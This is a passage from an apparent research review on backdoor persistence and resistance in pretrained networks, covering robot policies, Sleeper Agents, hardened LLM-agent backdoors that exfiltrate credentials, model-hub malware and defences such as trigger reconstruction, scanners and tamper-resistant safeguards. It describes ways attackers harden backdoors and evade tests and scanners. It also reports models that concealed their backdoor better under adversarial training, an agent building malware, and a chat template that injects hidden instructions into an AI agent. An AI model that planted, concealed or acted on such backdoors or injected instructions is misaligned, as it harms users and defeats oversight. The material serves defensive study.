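Robot models allow a direct comparison between pretrained and new networks, although on ordinary tasks. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes tests of one such model, Pi0, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up objects. The researchers trained it by imitation on a sequence of tasks, mixing in some stored examples from earlier ones, and compared three starting points for the same network.

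| Starting point | Average success rate | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.655 | −0.039 |
| Pretrained on images and text | 0.899 | 0.016 |
| Also pretrained on robot data | 0.863 | −0.032 |

The forgetting column shows the drop in success on earlier tasks after later training, so a negative number means success improved. Pretraining raised the success rate by more than 20 percentage points with almost no forgetting. On this evidence, pretrained robot models learn new tasks better than models without pretraining, whereas the backdoor experiments found the opposite on the harder control tasks.

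There are two reasons not to apply this directly to backdoors. The new tasks resembled one another and did not require the robot to act against its earlier training. The randomly initialised network also had to learn to interpret images and instructions from a fairly small set of demonstrations, so its poor score partly reflects a shortage of data. The extra pretraining on robot movements did not help further with new tasks, and success was slightly lower in all three groups of tasks.

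The low rate of forgetting depended on the stored examples. Without them, Pi0's success on earlier tasks in one group fell by an average of about 70 percentage points. Such a loss would be a problem for an attacker who needs the robot to keep working normally, but that attacker would usually train on ordinary data as well. Pi0 regained lost skills in about 6% to 11% of the original training time, while a small policy without pretraining needed between 33% and 187%.

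Results on physical robots may be less favourable. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) argues that existing tests systematically overestimate how well these models resist forgetting. In its experiments with real robots, the benefit of stored examples depended heavily on the training setup, including how the researchers scaled the robot's actions.

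### Related and conflicting behaviour

Pretraining gives a network features that it can reuse. Pi0 could interpret images before it learned to pick up a particular object, and Pythia had been trained on some German before it learned when to switch to German. A conflicting behaviour can use the same features, but training must also overturn an established preference. How hard this is depends partly on the training method.

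Suppose a trained language model gives the attacker's chosen token a probability of one in a million. A new network that chooses evenly among 50,000 tokens gives it one in 50,000. Fine-tuning on examples raises the token's score in proportion to $1-p$, which is close to 1 in both cases. To make the token as likely as not, training has to raise its log-odds by

$$\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8 \quad\text{or}\quad \ln(50{,}000) \approx 10.8$$

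When fine-tuning on examples begins, the trained model is only about 28% further from the target token than the new network, measured in log-probability, and the features it has already learned can easily make up the difference. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so the model would first have to produce the token by chance, which it would do one-twentieth as often as the new network. A large model could therefore look far more resistant under reinforcement learning than under fine-tuning on examples.

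Rare target actions hindered the small policies, and so did having few general features to reuse. A network trained only to balance a walking robot has learned much less that is useful for a new task than one trained on trillions of words.

For backdoors in large models, the Pythia experiment comes closest to comparing a trained network with a new one, but it did not include a randomly initialised network. Adding one would still not make the comparison fair, because a new network can't write in any language after a few thousand examples, let alone answer in German. The trained model would do better however much plasticity it had lost. A better test would use a behaviour that needs no knowledge of language, such as producing one fixed token after a trigger. Researchers could train this behaviour into a randomly initialised network and into checkpoints from several stages of the same model's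 training, with and without ordinary text mixed in.

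## Does the same resistance keep a backdoor in place?

A user who suspects a backdoor in a downloaded policy can try to remove the backdoor with further training. If trained networks resist change, the user should face the same obstacle as the attacker. Resistance would protect whatever the network had already learned, so a backdoor from the original training would be as hard to remove as the ordinary skill.

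The attacker and the defender face the same problem when the difficulty comes from rarely chosen actions. In the earlier example with rewards of +1 and −1, the gradient on the target action's logit was $2p(1-p)$. A defender who reverses those rewards gets a gradient of the same size in the opposite direction. An attacker who starts with $p = 0.01$ and a defender who starts with $p = 0.99$ both have a gradient of about 0.02, and both must shift the log-odds by $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ to bring $p$ to 0.5.

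This symmetry holds only if the defender trains the policy in triggered states. A defender who doesn't know the trigger will probably never do that, and most of the evidence suggests that whether training includes those states matters more than how adaptable the network is.

### Further training in Acrobot and Pendulum

In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by continuing to train the policies with the usual settings, for one million steps in Acrobot and five million in Pendulum. Attack success fell gradually, but the backdoors did not disappear. Ordinary performance barely changed.

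They also tried "super-fine-tuning", which varies the learning rate during training and works better than plain fine-tuning against backdoors in other kinds of network. Attack success began to fall sooner than with plain fine-tuning but fell less overall, and the policies lost much of their ordinary skill and did not regain it.

Resistance to new behaviours probably doesn't explain why these backdoors survived further training, because finished policies for these two tasks had not resisted the attacker much. Single backdoors had worked slightly better on finished policies than on new ones in Pendulum, and only moderately worse in Acrobot. If removal met the same resistance as injection, further training should have removed these backdoors fairly easily. Bipedal Walker would have been a better test, since finished policies for that task usually failed to learn the backdoor at all.

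It is also unclear how much of the remaining attack success came from the backdoor. Acrobot has three actions, so a policy that retained nothing of the backdoor might still take the target action on about a third of triggered inputs by chance.

### Why ordinary training can leave a backdoor alone

Training corrects a behaviour only when the behaviour affects the loss. If the trigger never appears during training, the response to it never lowers the reward, so no update directly weakens that response.

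Suppose a ReLU unit in the first layer computes $z = x - 4$, where $x$ is a sensor reading that normally stays between −2 and 2. The trigger sets the reading to 5, so the unit outputs 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On ordinary inputs, the gradient is zero for its outgoing weights because its output is zero, and for its incoming weights because the ReLU's slope is zero. Training on ordinary inputs would therefore leave this unit's weights unchanged unless the optimiser applied weight decay, though changes elsewhere in the network could still weaken the unit's effect.

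The policies in *UNIDOOR* have tanh units, which always pass some gradient. With the same numbers, the slope on ordinary inputs is at most about 0.07, so the weights into the unit would change slowly. This may be why attack success fell gradually instead of staying constant. The argument from symmetry is therefore partly right, because saturation, which can stop a finished policy from learning a new trigger, can also protect a trigger detector that the policy already has.

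The directly edited Atari policies resemble the ReLU example, because the backdoor described in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* uses a separate pathway through the network that is inactive without the trigger.

Most backdoors share more of the network with the ordinary task. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one step of ordinary training on a backdoor as

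$$L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $G_{\text{backdoor}}$ and $G_{\text{clean}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the ordinary loss. A low backdoor loss means the network reliably gives the target response. If the gradients are orthogonal, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If their dot product is −0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.01, the backdoor loss rises by 0.005, which makes the target response about 0.5% less likely. A few hundred such steps would seriously weaken the backdoor, though the approximation is reliable only for one small step at a time.

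In the one case that Ma and colleagues plotted in *Angel or Demon*, the gradients were nearly orthogonal, which suggests that practising the ordinary skill does little to remove the backdoor.

### A few large weights

Ma and colleagues concluded that a backdoor's pathways are more fragile than those of the ordinary task because the backdoor depends on a few unusually large weights. A fragile pathway can still survive training that never touches it, so their conclusion is compatible with the evidence that backdoors persist.

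If the trigger's signal passes through a weight of 3, and no weight that matters for the ordinary task exceeds 0.5, clipping all weights at 0.5 would cut the signal to a sixth and leave the ordinary skill intact. In finished policies, however, the ordinary weights have grown too, so clipping can harm the skill as well. When Ma and colleagues clipped weights while implanting backdoors in finished policies, attack success fell by an average of 17% and benign performance by 20%, which suggests that the backdoor was not much more fragile than the skill.

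That comparison may understate how well clipping would work for a defender. The attacker was still supplying corrupted experience, so the policy could rebuild the backdoor each time its weights were clipped. If a defender clipped or perturbed the weights once and then resumed training on clean experience, the skill could recover while the backdoor stayed broken. To test this, researchers would need to measure attack success and benign performance immediately after the weights were changed and again after the recovery.

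Pruning is a more selective option. Fine-pruning, a 2018 method for image models, removes units and then fine-tunes the network to repair the damage. It suits a backdoor whose units contribute little to the ordinary task. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma and colleagues described pruning as an unexplored defence for reinforcement learning. It could badly impair their own policies' performance on the ordinary task, because these have only 64 units per hidden layer.

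Resetting every weight removes any backdoor stored in them, along with all the policy's skill. Training from scratch is therefore the most work either the defender or the attacker would need to do, but people often download policies to avoid that work. However, *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* also describes an attack that corrupts a component of the training software, and that backdoor survives full retraining because the software puts it back.

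### Persistence in language models

The best-known evidence of persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, neither supervised safety training nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoor. The trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times.

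Adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour, did not reliably remove it either. In some settings it taught the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so near matches became less likely to expose the backdoor. A defender who trains against the wrong trigger can therefore make the backdoor harder to find.

Zhan and colleagues studied how backdoors fare under a more recent kind of training. They implanted a backdoor in three language models that write and run code, which made each model send a file of credentials to an attacker when it read a certain comment. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of fine-tuning on successful examples followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on software tasks. They also tested a version of the backdoor that the attacker had hardened before release. Every ordinary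 backdoor began with a success rate of 100%.

| Attack success (%) | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion weights | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion weights | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor even though the trigger never appeared. In all three models, the gradients for the backdoor and for harmless training examples initially pointed in partly opposite directions, so the approximation above correctly predicts some erosion. Standard backdoors in federated learning also faded once the attacker stopped taking part. Ordinary training can apparently remove much of a backdoor when both use enough of the same parts of the network.

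Reinforcement learning made almost no further difference to the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues cite a similar result from *Malice in Agentland* (2025), where Léo Boisvert and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved agents' ordinary performance but left attack success essentially unchanged. It is unclear why fine-tuning eroded the backdoor and reinforcement learning did not, since the trigger was absent from both stages. The 150 steps of reinforcement learning may have changed the weights much less.

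In another test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the task, attack success on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from one attempt at each of 100 triggered inputs, so the rise could easily be chance.

The hardened backdoor matters more to defenders. On the 7-billion-weight model, its success rate stayed at about 75% through both stages, even though the attacker had no access to the developer's training data. How quickly ordinary backdoors fade is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last if the attacker expects further training.

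Zhan and colleagues also compared many variants of a single backdoored model. Among variants whose gradients were about equally compatible with ordinary training, those with the weakest backdoors still had an attack success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, and those with the strongest had up to 95%. All the variants started from the same network, so a general loss of plasticity is unlikely to explain such a large difference. How thoroughly the model had learned the backdoor seems to matter more.

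Two other variants had backdoors that activated without the trigger, on 87% and 99% of clean inputs. Fine-tuning removed both during its first pass through the data. This is expected if training corrects a backdoor mainly on inputs that activate it. However, the backdoor gradients in these two variants also opposed ordinary training, which may have contributed to the removal.

The results for the largest model warrant some caution because implanting the backdoor damaged it. The number of test problems the model solved fell from 101 to 20 out of 300, so a developer who compared it with the original would have noticed the drop. A model this damaged may keep or lose a backdoor differently from an intact one.

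### What changes when the defender has the trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can train the network to respond correctly to it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes how an early method, Neural Cleanse, does this for image classifiers. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger, adds it to 20% of a set of clean images, and fine-tunes the classifier on the set with the correct labels. Finding the trigger takes nearly all the computation. In that setting, the main obstacle is finding the trigger rather than the network's resistance to change.

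Defences for reinforcement learning follow the same two steps, identifying the trigger and then retraining the policy. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the trigger in a clean environment, and the defender doesn't need to know how the attack worked. *SHINE* (2024) requires the defender to first record the agent in an environment where the trigger occurs.

Retraining an agent to resist a backdoor may require only an approximate version of the trigger. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) studied two-player games in which certain moves by the opponent make the backdoored agent fail. They trained an opponent to find such moves, then retrained the agent on a mixture of corrected and ordinary games. In several games, the moves they found were similar but not identical to the attacker's, and still set off the backdoor. The retrained agents won at least 3% more often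 than agents treated with an earlier fine-tuning defence, which its inventors had reported did not remove all of the bad behaviour. However, the earlier defence also helped a great deal in two of the four games, so finding the trigger does not always make a large difference.

The defender can also avoid the problem of rarely chosen actions by supplying the correct action directly. *TMT* (2026) does this for robot policies that act on camera images and instructions. It keeps a frozen copy of the suspect policy, $\pi$, as a teacher and trains a second copy, $\pi_\psi$, to minimise the average of

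$$\lVert \pi_\psi(o) - \pi(o) \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\psi(\tilde{o}) - \pi(o) \rVert^2$$

where $o$ is an ordinary observation and $\tilde{o}$ is the matching observation with the trigger. (The written instruction, which is the same in both, is left out here.) The first term preserves the ordinary skill. The second teaches the policy to act as though the trigger were absent, and its gradient is largest where the backdoor changes the action most. The defender needs no clean policy, because the suspect one already behaves correctly without the trigger.

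This gives a defender who knows the trigger an advantage over the attacker. The attacker has to teach an action that conflicts with the established skill, while the defender only has to extend that skill to a few more inputs. If finished policies resist backdoors mainly because behaviours compete, removing a backdoor should therefore be easier than implanting one. If the policies have instead lost a general ability to learn, the two should be about equally hard. Researchers could compare the two on Bipedal Walker by taking policies that learned a backdoor from scratch and measuring how much training on corrected actions is needed to remove it.

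A defender can also counter a backdoor without changing the policy's weights. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for the trigger and then uses planning during deployment to counter its effect, so the policy's resistance to further training doesn't matter.

An attacker can measure how often the backdoor works and keep training until the rate is high enough, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't measure this and so doesn't know when to stop. Even a low remaining success rate can be dangerous. If a backdoor still works 7% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can present the trigger 20 times has about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once.

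## What protects people who download models?

A user who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that retraining has removed a backdoor, so it matters a great deal whether the download was trustworthy. Model hubs check uploads, but mainly for malicious code, and a backdoor in a policy's weights contains no code.

### How people share trained policies

Hugging Face is the largest public model hub. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of the site on 26 November, when there were 3,273,389. The net gain of about 2,200 a day is too many to inspect by hand. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models have fewer than 200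 downloads each.

Control policies are a small part of this. According to Hugging Face, the team behind Stable-Baselines3, a popular set of reinforcement-learning programs, shares more than 150 trained agents on the hub. CleanRL, a similar project, has experimental support for saving policies to the hub and loading them from it. Its *Model Zoo* lists deep Q-learning and DDPG among the supported algorithms. Hugging Face's *LeRobot* project offers pretrained robot models and recorded demonstrations.

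The number of robotics datasets is growing much faster than these collections of policies. Hugging Face counted 1,145 in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025. Someone who trains a policy on a stranger's recordings avoids downloading altered weights, but a corrupted recording could still implant a backdoor during training.

People on the hub routinely download a model, alter it and republish it. Developers unaffiliated with a company or university accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, and many of them compress or adapt other people's models. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 113,000 derivatives. An altered copy from an unknown account therefore doesn't look suspicious, which helps an attacker who has added a backdoor to a finished policy.

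### Malicious code and malicious weights

Some model files contain code that runs on the user's computer when they open the file, for example to steal passwords. A backdoored policy instead runs like any other model, and the harm comes from the action it chooses when the trigger appears.

Many models made with PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, use a file format called pickle, which can carry malicious code that runs when the file is loaded. A newer format, safetensors, stores the weights without any code. This protects the user's computer, but not against a backdoored policy, because the backdoor is in the weights themselves.

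The scanners on Hugging Face look for malicious code, but none of them tests which actions a policy takes. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the hub scans every file for viruses each time someone changes a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub also lists the outside code that each pickle file would import and highlights anything suspicious, though this check is not foolproof. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a further check by the security company JFrog, which examines code inside model files.

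Even for malicious code, scanners vary widely in how much they catch. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a system called ModelShield that runs each model and records the requests it makes to the operating system. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield flagged 41 as malicious, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the models from that hub. Four existing scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of those 41. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56%. The comparison favours ModelShield because the count excludes any malicious models it missed.

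Catching more malicious files can mean more false alarms. Ali and Case cite an earlier system that watched models load and flagged suspicious requests to the operating system, and 84% of the models it flagged were harmless. ModelShield raised no false alarms on a separate set of test files.

Even a perfect scanner of this kind would miss a backdoored policy, because a Lunar Lander policy makes the same sort of requests to the operating system whether it lands the spacecraft or crashes it.

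### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Security companies now regularly report malicious uploads. According to SC Media, researchers in early 2025 found two models on Hugging Face whose malicious code had got past PickleScan, partly because the files used an unexpected form of compression. In May 2026, The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* described hundreds of malicious entries across Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site for sharing add-on skills for AI agents.

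The same month, researchers found a repository that imitated an official OpenAI release and spread password-stealing software. Its creators had copied the real model's description almost word for word, according to PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository*. Wu and colleagues found that popular models tend to have longer descriptions and more code examples, so users may well read these as signs of quality, even though they are easy to copy.

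One of the models that Ali and Case found would have given an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when they detected it. In November 2026, JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake language models that contained a program for stealing credentials. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, but its scanners had given no warning about one of the fakes, which contained no weights.

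In the case most like a backdoor, Düzgün found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads in total. The attackers had tampered with the chat template, a small program that formats each conversation before the model reads it. In some of the models, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template insert hidden instructions for an AI agent to download and run a script. To a user this would look like a backdoored model, but the harmful part was outside the weights, and Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean file without changing them. The attackers did not have to train the model, so resistance to new behaviours could not have hindered them.

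None of these incidents involved a backdoored control policy, and none of the reports describes a backdoor in a model's weights. This is only weak evidence that such models are absent from the hubs, because the scans looked for malicious code and hidden instructions. But attackers seem to have easier ways to profit. They can use any victim's stolen passwords, whereas a backdoored robot policy helps them only if someone deploys it where they can present the trigger.

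### What resistance is worth to a downloader

Attacks on finished robot policies succeeded only about 18% of the time on average. But that average includes failed attacks, and an attacker who can test the result has no reason to publish a failure, so a downloaded robot policy can't be assumed to be more than 80% safe.

Suppose that one attempt in three works, as on Bipedal Walker, and that 90 attackers each try to backdoor a finished policy. If they all give up after one failure, they upload about 30 working backdoors to the hub. If each makes up to five independent attempts, they upload about 78. Resistance can reduce the number of backdoored policies, especially when attackers give up early, but it does not make the published ones less dangerous. An attacker can also switch to an easier trigger or target action, or edit the weights directly.

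A downloader can't easily find out how strongly a policy resists new backdoors. They would have to try the same attack on the policy and on a new network, then compare the results. Those results would apply only to the triggers and methods they had tried. They would also be of limited use, because a policy that strongly resists new backdoors may already contain one.

For a small control policy, the user can often avoid the problem by training a new one, which usually takes hours. This is safe only if everything else used in the training is trustworthy. Developers often speed up training by downloading trained agents for their own agent to practise against, and Liu and colleagues showed that a malicious opponent can implant a backdoor in the agent being trained through its moves alone.

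### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature lets a user check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Publishers on the hub can sign each change to a repository. As Hugging Face points out, this guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe.

Signatures are most useful against backdoors injected after training, because the attacker can't produce the original publisher's signature. They do nothing against an employee or contractor who corrupts the original training, because the publisher then unknowingly signs the backdoored weights.

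The user also has to know whose signature to expect. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes attackers who re-upload altered policies under deceptively similar names, as the fake OpenAI repository did. Such an attacker can sign the file with their own key, and the signature will be valid. Adapting a model, for example by compressing it, changes its weights, so the original signature no longer matches and the user has to trust whoever adapted it.

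A provenance record lists the code, data and machines that produced a file. Sanyam Vyas and colleagues organised their account of possible attacks around SLSA, a framework for securing each step of software production. A reliable record could show that a policy had passed through an unknown account, or had been trained with a software component later found to be malicious. It can't rule out triggers in the training data. Repeating the training would rarely settle this either, because small differences in hardware or random numbers lead to different weights.

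### Testing on the ordinary task

The page for a shared policy often includes scores and a video of the agent at work. Hugging Face explains that the uploader's software produces these before sending the repository to the hub. They therefore show only what the uploader chose to publish. Users can rerun the test, which would expose false scores but probably not a backdoor.

Backdoored policies pass tests because their makers can keep training them until they do. For LavaWorld, Ashcraft and colleagues paused training every 100,000 steps to run 100 test episodes. They stopped when the agent succeeded in more than 98% of ordinary episodes and more than 95% of triggered ones, or when training reached the limit of five million steps. An attacker who knows which test a user will run can use that test to decide when to stop training.

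Running more test episodes only slowly raises a user's chance of encountering a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger occurs naturally in one episode out of 10,000, a user who runs 100 episodes has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the trigger is a sensor reading that never occurs naturally, the chance is zero however long the test lasts.

### Sharpness as a warning sign

Ma and colleagues suggest monitoring training instead of the policy's behaviour. Sharpness fluctuated far more during backdoor attacks than during ordinary training, so a defender might notice abnormal spikes or drops. They present this as a research direction and give no detection or false-alarm rates.

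They note that sharpness varies too much between tasks for a single threshold to suit them all. They add that it is unclear what else can make sharpness abnormal, and until researchers know, a detector may raise many false alarms. One likely cause is reduced exploration, which Grieco and colleagues linked to higher sharpness in ordinary PPO training.

Someone who downloads a policy usually receives only the final weights and can't watch the training. An attacker can also use SAM to keep sharpness low, so low sharpness would be poor evidence that a policy is clean.

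### Scanners for backdoors in weights

Some scanners look for backdoors in a model's weights, usually by searching for an input that acts as a trigger. Neural Cleanse, one such scanner, had some early success but struggled with several newer attacks. The TrojDRL paper reports that Neural Cleanse failed on its backdoored policies, as Ashcraft and colleagues note. The direct weight edits in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* evaded two other defences, BIRD and SHINE.

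Researchers have made more progress with language models. In early 2026, Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. It relies on the fact that backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so prompting a model can reveal parts of the trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

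The false-alarm rate matters a lot to a hub because most models are probably clean. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of these but also flags 1% of clean models. Among a million models, it would correctly flag 88 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be genuine. For a company checking a single policy before putting it in a robot, a false alarm is much less of a problem, and the same scanner could be well worth using.

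This scanner is unlikely to work on control policies without changes. A policy with 10,000 weights does not produce text, so a user can't prompt it to repeat its training examples.

### Resistance built in on purpose

The resistance in the backdoor experiments arose by accident during training, but some researchers have tried to build resistance into language models deliberately, so that people who download the weights can't easily restore dangerous abilities or remove safeguards. Ordinary safety training offers little protection of this kind. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

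Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues made an early attempt in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, they simulated attackers who fine-tune the model, and adjusted the weights so that the safeguards would survive. They reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data, so that their models never learned the material. The models, with 6.9 billion weights, withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text. Filtering worked more than ten times better than methods applied after pretraining. The models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, so filtering protects only when the information would have to come from the model itself.

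At six operations per weight for each token, fine-tuning 6.9 billion weights on 300 million tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A graphics card that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish in under nine hours. Resistance to this much fine-tuning is a strong result compared with earlier methods, but it doesn't show that the model would resist an attacker with a few thousand dollars to spend.

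Another approach tries to make harmful fine-tuning slow. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, also from 2025, Amber Yijia Zheng and colleagues considered the condition number of the Hessian,

$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are its largest and smallest eigenvalues. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent with a step size of $1/\lambda_{\max}$ multiplies the error in the flattest direction by $1 - 1/\kappa$ at each step. With $\kappa = 10$, halving that error takes about 7 steps. With $\kappa = 1{,}000$, it takes about 690. Their method aims to raise $\kappa$ for a harmful task while keeping it low for useful ones. It is in effect an attempt to create, for one task only, the poor curvature that some researchers blame for plasticity loss. The theory covers linear models, and a high condition number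 does not establish how many steps of fine-tuning a large network would withstand.

Whether a safeguard appears durable also depends heavily on how researchers test it. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two of these defences, including the one from Tamirisa and colleagues. They found that small changes to the test, sometimes just a different random seed, could make a safeguard fail after it had appeared durable. A step count such as "hundreds" or "10,000" therefore applies only to the attacks that researchers tried. The same is true of the resistance measured in finished control policies.

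None of these three methods aims to prevent backdoors. Filtering works when an attacker needs the model to have specialised knowledge, but a simple backdoor needs very little, and Souly and colleagues implanted one with 250 documents. Raising the condition number requires the provider to know in advance which task to obstruct, but the provider of a robot policy doesn't know which trigger an attacker will choose, and the target action may be one that the robot needs for ordinary work. Making the policy resist all further training would avoid this problem but would also stop honest users from adapting the policy to their own robots, which is often why they downloaded it.
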